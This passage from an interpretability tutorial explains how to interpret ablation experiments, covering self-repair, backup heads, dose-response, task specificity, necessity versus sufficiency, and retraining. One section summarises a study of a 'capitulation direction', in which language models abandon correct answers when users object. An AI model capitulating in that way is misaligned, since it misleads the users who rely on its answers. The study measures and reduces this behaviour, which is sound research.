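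An experimenter who finds little change should report how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Suppose ablating a bed unit turns 4 of 200 bedroom photographs from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.2 points (√6 / 200). The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 3.4, so the experimenter can claim that the loss is probably below 3.5 points, but not that it is zero.

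### Copies and backup heads

The second bed unit in the six-unit example behaved the same way whether or not the first was present. Self-repair is different because some parts of the network change their behavior when another part is removed.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an example in GPT-2 small. They used the same kind of name-completion task as Li and Janson, in which the correct answer is the name that has appeared only once. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

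"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference between the correct name and the other name in the sentence fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, although the model should have failed if these heads did all the copying.

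When Wang and colleagues traced the output again, they found that other heads were now supplying the name. They called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like the name movers and two copied both names equally. The other two tended to copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so an experimenter studying only the intact model would have had little reason to suspect that they could act as backups.

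One way to find such candidates is to look at the weights instead of the activations. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that uses a head's weights to infer which relations between tokens it implements. The method classified all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name-copying heads and found 31 more name-copying heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. It can only suggest candidates, because a head that can copy names may not do so in the task at hand. The same name movers also implement many other relations.

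An experimenter can tell whether another part of the network is a copy or a backup of the ablated part by measuring its contribution before and after the ablation. A copy contributes the same amount both times, while a backup contributes more after the ablation.

### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. If dropout were the only cause, researchers could ignore self-repair in models trained without it.

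But the model in *The Hydra Effect*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, showed self-repair although its training involved no dropout. It has 7 billion parameters and belongs to the Chinchilla family. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by substituting its output on other prompts, and they compared two quantities:

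- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's most likely token, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all the later layers recompute.

The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of that layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The late multilayer perceptrons, which normally push down the logit of the most likely token, also pushed it down less.

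In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly added 2 to the logit would therefore seem to add only about 0.6 in an ablation experiment. Compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation still showed part of a layer's effect.

Dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network temporarily, which would reward robustness as dropout does, but they did not test this. They also could not tell whether the later layers rebuild the feature that the ablated layer would have supplied or only restore the logit. This difference matters when testing reliance on a feature, because a model that rebuilds the feature from other information still depends on it.

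### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define the repair as whatever part of the change in the output the head's own contribution does not explain:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation reduces its direct effect to roughly 0, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then

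self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda attribute to later parts working worse without the head.

The self-repair experiments covered a million tokens of text for each of several models and fewer tokens for others. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct answer.

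Some of the repair was a side effect of arithmetic. Just before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too, and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except this step,

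change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though no other part of the model responds to the ablation.

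Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they regard as a rough indication. The result also depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They advise against zero ablation for this reason. An experimenter can also hold LayerNorm's divisor at its intact value during the ablation.

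Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally cancel some of the ablated head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

A few such neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. For more than 40% of the tokens examined in one test on Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In a test on a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore considered self-repair "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

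Ablating a feature may change little because each layer treats its input as a draft of the prediction and corrects what is still wrong with it. Under this hypothesis, an early head might normally copy a name and also signal that the name has been copied. Ablating that head removes both the copy and the signal, so a later head that can also copy names does so. An experiment by Rushing and Nanda supports this: backup heads in GPT-2 small began to copy names when given the input that the name mover heads normally receive. However, some basic kinds of head do not seem to have any backup.

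### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation and is not a reaction to damage. On their account, even in the intact model, later units oppose or reinforce a given unit in proportion to its signal. Ablation changes that signal, so the opposition or reinforcement changes too.

One study examined how the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judge whether a statement is true. It paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the study calls the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

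Suppose the core has activity a on the current statement and a different activity on its partner, and let m be the midpoint of the two. If the experimenter sets the activity to v, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

The intact model has a dose of 1. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the core the activity that belongs to the opposite verdict. Each of the usual ablation methods also produces a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. The table shows these doses for two invented pairs of statements. In pair 1, the core's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. In pair 2, it is 5 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. The mean of all four values is 4.25.

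| Core's activity on the true statement | Dose, pair 1 | Dose, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation (4.25) | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Partner's activity | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | −2 | −9 |

Mean ablation leaves an eighth of the signal in pair 1 but reverses it in pair 2, at half its original strength. Zero ablation overshoots in both pairs, and by much more in pair 2, because that pair's two activities are close together and far from 0.

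Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit contributes to the verdict at each dose. They did this by swapping its activity for the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the model's margin for the right verdict fell. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is a constant, and γ is a fixed slope for that unit. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core and is called a counterweight, while a unit with a positive slope passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. One counterweight neuron in the Qwen model contributes about −1.8 − 1.2λ. It lowers the margin by 3.0 in the intact model (λ = 1), by 1.8 when the core's signal is gone (λ = 0), and by 0.6 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). An experimenter who only saw the model before and after the ablation would record a recovery of 1.2, although the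 neuron followed the same rule throughout.

An ordinary ablation measures a unit only with the signal intact and with it removed. A line can pass through any two points, so these measurements can't show whether the unit changes linearly with the signal or switches on in response to damage. Removing only part of the signal can distinguish the two. With half the signal left, a linear unit should have made half of its change, while a unit that switches on late should have made little or none.

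Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons or channels of attention heads, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The slope test shows that these 68 directions respond to the core, but not that they respond linearly. The evidence for linearity is that lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

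They also tested the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by swapping the activity of two of the name-mover heads. Of the ten known heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, all offsetting the change, and five of those seven were backup heads. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that normally lowers the name's logit, while the slopes of the five backup heads add up to only −0.31. Much of the apparent compensation by backup heads may therefore have come from this one head suppressing the name less.

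The evidence is quite limited. The main experiments cover one task and one position in the text. The line holds only between doses of 1 and −1, and responses level off outside that range, so it may not describe zero ablation. Even within the range, a curve through the same three points predicted the held-out contributions better than the line, although the curvature was small. The results therefore support a smooth, roughly proportional response more than an exactly proportional one.

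The dose account may also conflict less with Rushing and Nanda's earlier view than it appears to. If resample ablation delivers a different dose on every prompt, the repair should look noisy even when each unit follows a fixed rule. But Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where no matched prompt defines the dose, and found that different neurons did the repair on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues show that one mechanism explains much of the compensation on a narrow task, but whether it explains the rest remains open. The two studies also differ on LayerNorm, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

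The meaning of a small effect depends on its cause. If another component cancels some of the ablated component's effect on the output in the intact model, the total effect is a fair measure of how much the prediction relies on the ablated component. If another head takes over a job it wasn't doing before, the prediction is robust to losing the component but may still need the feature, which the other head now supplies.

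### Ablating parts together

When copies or backups hide the effect of ablating a feature, the experimenter can ablate them along with the original, but usually doesn't know where they all are. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 trios and about 481 million sets of five.

A greedy search takes far fewer tests, 710 to find a set of five parts. The experimenter ablates the part whose removal does the most damage, then tests each remaining part with the first one still off, and so on. This will expose backups, which are parts that matter only after the others have been removed. However, a greedy search can miss parts whose removal has no effect unless they are removed together. In network A, for example, the first round finds nothing if the experimenter records only whether the answer is right.

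Wang and colleagues compared random and greedy choices of heads to ablate. They had identified 26 heads that they believed did the name-completion task. With every other head ablated, these 26 retained 87% of the model's logit difference. But the 26 could pass this test even if the list was incomplete because it left out a backup head.

They therefore removed the same subset of heads from the 26 listed heads and from the full model. If the list is complete, the removal should affect both equally, and a gap means that the full model has backup components missing from the list. The gaps were small for ten random subsets and for whole groups of heads with the same function. But a greedy search then found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

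Random subsets miss such cases because a large gap may appear only when a particular combination of heads is removed. If a random subset includes each head with probability 1/2, it includes all of a given set of eight heads 1 time in 256. Ten such subsets have only about a 4% chance of finding a gap that depends on removing all eight.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the same contrast to the weights of a whole language model. They trained a small model with 67 million parameters and split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. About 10,000 pieces were in use. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each position in a text, about 205 on average. Removing the rest at that position should not change the output. This removes weights instead of fixing activities, but the question is the same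 as in an ordinary ablation.

Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still work when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters, but removing either one alone changes it by 3. An ablation that removes every carrier of a feature can therefore have no effect if it also removes something that offsets the feature's effect.

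Checking every combination of unimportant pieces is impossible, because there are about 9,800 of them at a position and the number of ways to switch them on or off has nearly 3,000 digits. The model should also survive partial removal, which adds still more cases. The test therefore uses two kinds of mask. A random mask sets the strength of each unimportant piece by chance. An adversarial mask starts from some setting and adjusts the strengths step by step in whichever direction damages the output most.

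Random and worst-case masks give very different results on the same model. Under random masks, its loss on new text rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. The effect of worst-case masks was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the original model's and grows as they differ. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adjusting the masks, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so with enough searching, removing pieces that supposedly don't matter destroys the model's predictions.

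But a worst-case mask can be too strict. With thousands of pieces to adjust, the search can combine many tiny disturbances that would almost never occur together, so that a sensible account of the model fails the test. Bushnaq and colleagues do not fully answer how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically perform, and on which inputs.

To test whether a network relies on a single feature, such as one for beds, the experimenter can ablate it and run a limited search for copies or backups. They would use both random sets and a short greedy search to look for other units whose removal now damages predictions on bedrooms. Any search will find some units whose removal does damage, so they also need to ablate the same units with the bed feature intact and compare. Units whose removal does much more damage when the bed feature is missing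 are likely to be its copies or backups. If no units show this difference on photographs that weren't used in the search, the small effect of ablating the bed feature is much better evidence that the network doesn't use it.

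## When ablating a feature changes much: does the feature promote correct predictions?

If accuracy drops sharply after an ablation, the network relied on something the ablation removed or disturbed. Before concluding that the chosen feature promotes correct predictions, the experimenter has to rule out other causes of the drop, check that accuracy drops mainly on predictions that should depend on the feature, and test whether restoring the feature brings back the correct answers.

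### What else can cause a large drop

Suppose that zeroing a unit thought to detect beds lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 20 points. The network may have lost its information about beds, but the drop could also have other causes.

The replacement value may have pushed the network off-distribution, as setting the unit to zero did when its activity was usually 5. Repeating the ablation with several replacement values shows how much the drop in performance depends on the choice of value.

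The unit may also carry other features. To check this, the experimenter needs matched images with and without the feature, ideally the same photograph with the bed edited out, and can then calculate

effect of the feature = drop on images with the feature − drop on matched images without it

If ablation does as much damage to bedrooms without a visible bed, the unit's information about beds doesn't explain the drop.

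A third possibility is that the unit supplies something every task needs, like the two universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating it would then also lower accuracy on unrelated classes, such as airfields.

The table shows what these checks might find for four hypothetical units, in points of accuracy lost.

| What the unit supplies | Bedrooms with a bed | Bedrooms without a bed | Airfields | Bedrooms with a bed, mean ablation |
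|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about beds | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Information about beds and lamps | 20 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Information that every class needs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| A constant that later layers expect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Finally, ablating the unit may make later layers malfunction. For example, a later unit that normally offsets the bed unit's activity may now push the prediction towards a wrong class. To measure how much the later layers contribute to the drop, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding them at their intact activities. If the score for "bedroom" falls by 2 with the later layers held and by 5 when they can respond, their response accounts for 3 of the 5 points. Those 3 points don't necessarily reflect a malfunction, because later layers may use the information about beds to compute something useful. Replacing the unit's activity with its value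 from the matched photograph without a bed helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a realistic value is less likely to cause a malfunction.

### The ladder of causal claims

Huang ranks the claims that researchers make about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The table applies this ranking to a bed unit. Huang discusses the evidence for the three strongest claims, and the tests for the other two are standard.

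| Rung | Claim about the bed unit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | It is more active when a bed is present | Activity on labelled images |
| Decodability | Its activity can predict whether a bed is present | A classifier that works on new images and beats one trained on shuffled labels |
| Intervention effect | Changing its activity changes the predictions | An ablation, on images not used to choose the unit, that does more damage than matched random ablations |
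| Specific contribution | It matters more for predictions that depend on beds than for others | A larger drop on those predictions than on unrelated ones, by a wider margin than random units show |
| Mechanistic role | It computes something identifiable that later layers use in a known way | Replacing activities along the path from input to output, testing how the effect depends on the input, and moving the activity in a chosen direction |

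Huang places the five copying heads in GPT-2 small on the third rung because their apparent preference for copying over arithmetic did not hold up in the larger sample. The clearer preference in DistilGPT2 is some evidence for the fourth rung, though it comes from comparing copying with only one other task.

Ablating a unit can change a network's predictions even if the unit carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit's activity is exactly 5 for every photograph. No classifier could decode anything about the photograph from that activity, but setting it to zero could still ruin the predictions. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't show that the unit carries the feature.

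### Ablating a direction that failed validation

Conversely, a researcher can decode a feature that the network does not seem to use. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a language model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one because the user objects. They looked for a direction in the residual stream that distinguished conversations in which the model switched from those in which it kept its answer. They averaged the difference in activity between the two outcomes, comparing only conversations about the same question.

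They tested each direction on questions they hadn't used to calculate it. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A direction passed validation if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and it clearly beat directions calculated from shuffled labels. They fixed this threshold before collecting any data.

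Of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the three largest passed. Aamir and Bin Adil then projected the direction out at every layer in two of these three and, as a negative control, in a smaller model whose direction had failed. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | AUROC | Validation | Correct answers abandoned for a wrong one, intact | Change after ablation |
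|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | Passed narrowly | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5 7B prevented about a quarter of the switches. Ablating the rejected direction was a control that tested whether projecting out any direction at every layer would change the model's behaviour. A similar drop in switches from this control would have made the 7B result less convincing.

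The control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the main one, because its confidence interval includes a drop of 4.8 points. It was also run on a different, smaller model, and a disturbance that does nothing to one model could still affect another. Projecting out directions calculated from shuffled labels in Qwen2.5 7B itself would have been a closer comparison.

The failed direction did better than its shuffled-label control, so it carried some information about whether the 1.5B model would capitulate. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction passes validation predicts whether ablating it matters, while statistical significance does not. Their evidence comes from only three models. They predict that ablation would have no effect in the third model that passed, Qwen2.5 14B (AUROC 0.720), but did not test this.

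### Two studies of specificity

Two 2026 studies tested whether the parts that matter for one task matter mainly for that task, and their results seem to conflict. One found that unrelated tasks share many important parts, while the other found that language models are modular.

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answering easier science questions, and answering harder science questions.

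For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's set, which they call its circuit, contained the parts that made this list for at least half of the examples. They zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 other examples of every task. They then calculated

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own set − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' sets

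They did this once for attention heads and whole multilayer perceptron blocks, and once for single neurons. The table gives results for two methods of estimating each part's contribution, EAP-IG and RelP. Necessity is the score described earlier, which subtracts the damage from ablating a random set.

| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
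|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average necessity score | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median share of one example's important parts that belong to the task's set | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Removing the heads and blocks that EAP-IG selected for a task greatly reduced performance on that task, but removing those selected for another task reduced it almost as much. The sets were largely the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six shared 14 of the model's 28 multilayer perceptron blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests a general-purpose role.

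Li and Subramani also ablated only the parts in one task's set that were not in another's. Ablating these parts for addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Neurons were much more specific, but few of them recurred across examples of the same task. In the name-completion task, ablating the 256 autoencoder latents that recurred across examples left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important latents for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while different latents select the name in each sentence.

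Han and colleagues studied only neurons, in six larger models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. As in the comparison of replacement values, they ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task (between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model) while the model did each of the other tasks. This time, they always replaced the neurons' activity with counterfactual activity. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in points.

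| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074). Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like the brain's.

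The specificity of the effect depends on how many neurons the experimenter removes. In Qwen2.5 32B, ablating the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 across domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain loss fell from about 13 to 2.6. The neurons that contribute most are also the most specialised, and a larger set includes many that contribute to other domains.

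Some of the similarity within a domain may come from the format of the questions. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. But Han and colleagues checked that the overlap between neurons did not come only from prompts having similar meanings. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else.

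The two studies mostly agree about neurons, since both found that sets of neurons are fairly specific. Li and Subramani's result about shared parts concerns whole heads and blocks, which Han and colleagues did not test. Part of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define specificity. When ablating neurons chosen for one addition task also damages performance on another addition task, Han and colleagues count that as evidence of a formal-reasoning module. Li and Subramani would count it against specificity, because they compare a task with every other task. Li and Subramani also required a neuron to recur across examples, while Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples.

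Li and Subramani advise researchers to be careful about claiming that a circuit is specific to one task. This advice applies most clearly to ablations of heads and blocks, where a large drop in performance may come from removing parts that every task needs. Neither study identifies the feature that a set of neurons represents. For example, finding that some neurons matter mainly for language tasks doesn't show whether the model relies on the subject's grammatical number when it chooses a verb.

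### Necessary and sufficient

A part is necessary for a prediction if the network no longer makes the prediction without it. It is sufficient if its activity is enough to produce the prediction when the other evidence for the feature is missing. An ablation tests necessity, and Li and Subramani measured only that. To test sufficiency, the experimenter starts from an input on which the network gives the wrong answer and puts back one part's activity:

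1. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and make a version with the feature edited out that it gets wrong.
2. Record the part's activity on the original.
3. Run the edited version, but give the part its recorded activity.
4. Check whether the right answer returns, and how much of the lost score does.

The share of the score that returns is

share restored = (score restored − score edited) / (score original − score edited)

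In network A, the sum is 2.5 on the original photograph. With the bed edited out, both bed units (units 1 and 2) are inactive and the sum falls to −1.5, which gives the wrong answer. Restoring only unit 1 raises the sum to 0.5, which recovers half of the lost score. Unit 1 is therefore sufficient for the correct answer here, although ablating it changes no answer.

In network C, a bed unit and a pillow unit each have a weight of 1, and the bias is −1.5. The sum is 0.5 on a photograph with both a bed and a pillow. Ablating the bed unit lowers the sum to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong, so the bed unit is necessary. On an edited photograph with neither object, the sum is −1.5, and putting back the bed unit raises it to −0.5. Again, half of the lost score returns, but the answer is still wrong, so the bed unit is not sufficient.

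| Part | Sum after ablating it in the original | Sum after restoring it in the edited version | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of network A | 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 (correct) | No | Yes |
| Bed unit of network C | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | Yes | No |

Whether a part is sufficient depends on the rest of the input. If the edited photograph for network A also had no lamp, restoring unit 1 would give a sum of −0.5 and a wrong answer.

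Han and colleagues chose neurons by estimating the effect of restoring each one, without performing the restoration. They multiplied the difference between a neuron's activities on the two inputs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that neuron. If a neuron has an activity of 3 on "The keys" and 1 on "The key", and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated contribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activities. Their ablations then tested only the effect of removing neurons, not of restoring them.

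Another way to test sufficiency is to keep a set of parts and ablate everything else, as Bau and colleagues did with the 20 ski-resort units. This is a harsher test, because it also removes any general processing the chosen parts depend on.

The experimenter can also raise a feature's activity on ordinary inputs, for example by activating the bed unit on a photograph of a kitchen. If the network now answers "bedroom", the unit promotes that answer. But the answer is wrong, so this test can't show whether the unit promotes correct predictions. Setting the unit far above its normal range can also push the network off-distribution.

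### When ablation improves predictions

A feature usually promotes a particular answer, which may be right or wrong. Suppose ablating a bed unit makes the network misclassify 30% of the bedrooms it used to get right, but corrects its answer on 10% of photographs of furniture shops, which it used to label as bedrooms. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how many photographs of each kind are in the test set.

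| Test set | Bedrooms lost | Shops corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bedrooms, 100 shops | 30 | 10 | −10 points |
| 20 bedrooms, 180 shops | 6 | 18 | +6 points |

A unit does the same thing whether it supports the right answer or a wrong one, so the sign of the overall effect of ablating it isn't enough to show whether the feature is useful. The experimenter should report how many answers were lost and how many were corrected, separately for inputs where the feature supports the right answer and inputs where it supports a wrong one. The capitulation direction is an example of a feature that supports wrong answers, because ablating it in Qwen2.5 7B helped the model keep its correct answers.

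The sign of the effect can also differ between networks. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied how small models identify who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", the model had to mark the words that answered the question. They scored the overlap with the right answer using F1, which runs from 0% to 100% and combines the share of marked words that were right with the share of right words that the model marked.

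They trained four models of different sizes and looked for neurons whose activity varied with a word's role, such as Agent (the one who acts) or Time. They set these neurons' weights to zero, trained the models further on the question task, and tested them on questions about that role. The table shows how many points F1 changed.

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Agent neurons removed, Agent questions | Time neurons removed, Time questions |
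|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |

Removing the Agent neurons lowered accuracy in the small models and raised it in the larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations, so the Agent neurons interfere with correct answers. A neuron can therefore respond selectively to a feature and still make the model less accurate on questions about that feature.

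Each figure comes from a single run, and the scores were very low. The 14.4-point gain took the largest model from 9.6% to 24.0%, although it scored 65.8% on the full task. A few changed answers could matter a lot at that level. Griffiths and Musolesi report a similar weakening or reversal of the Agent effect in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, using five runs each and random neurons as controls. Their results make the pattern more credible than the individual numbers.

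An ablation can also change a model's behaviour in a way unrelated to correctness. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) looked for neurons that keep a reasoning model writing after it has stated an answer. Temporarily zeroing these neurons made the model more likely to stop than zeroing random neurons did. Qi and Jiang used this response to decide when the model could stop early, but in their multiple-choice tests it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.502). They interpret it as a measure of how settled the model's answer is.

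The effect also depended on the point in the text. Changes that Qi and Jiang kept in place for the whole answer did not reliably shorten the reasoning, and one version made it longer. They suggest that neurons that only prolong the text at one point may be useful later. Ablating a feature at one position therefore may not show what it does at others.

### Remove and retrain

Replacement values can reduce the shock of an ablation, but the original network still has to process a state it was not trained on. Retraining is a more thorough way to deal with this problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed remove-and-retrain to evaluate methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. The procedure is as follows:

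1. Use the ranking method to find the most important pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of them, such as half, with an uninformative average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy of networks trained after removing random pixels.

The new networks were trained on altered images, so test images with missing pixels now resemble their training data. If their accuracy is still lower, it is probably because the images contain less useful information. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

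Retraining can also introduce an error. If the ranking method blanks out the bed in every bedroom photograph, the blank area may have the shape of a bed. A new network could then learn to recognise bedrooms from that shape, and the experimenter would underestimate how much information the removed pixels contained.

The main limitation is that this method tests new networks instead of the original one. Suppose a scene classifier relies entirely on beds to recognise bedrooms. A new network trained on photographs without beds might learn to use pillows and curtains and do just as well. This would show that the task doesn't require beds, but not that the original classifier didn't use them. Leavitt and Morcos's experiment, which penalised selective units during training, has the same limitation.

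Suppose accuracy on bedrooms is 80% in the original network, 50% after ablating the bed feature, and 75% in a new network trained without that feature. The 5-point gap between the original and new networks is evidence that information about beds helps with the task. It also suggests that the original network used some of that information, because the new network did not reach 80% without it.

The 25 points that retraining recovers are harder to interpret. Some may have been lost to the shock of the ablation, which doesn't count as reliance on beds. The rest may have been lost because the original network did rely on beds, and the retrained network uses other evidence instead. Retraining recovers both losses together, so it can't measure how much the original network relied on the feature. To separate them, the experimenter has to compare replacement values in the original network, using matched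 photographs with and without a bed.
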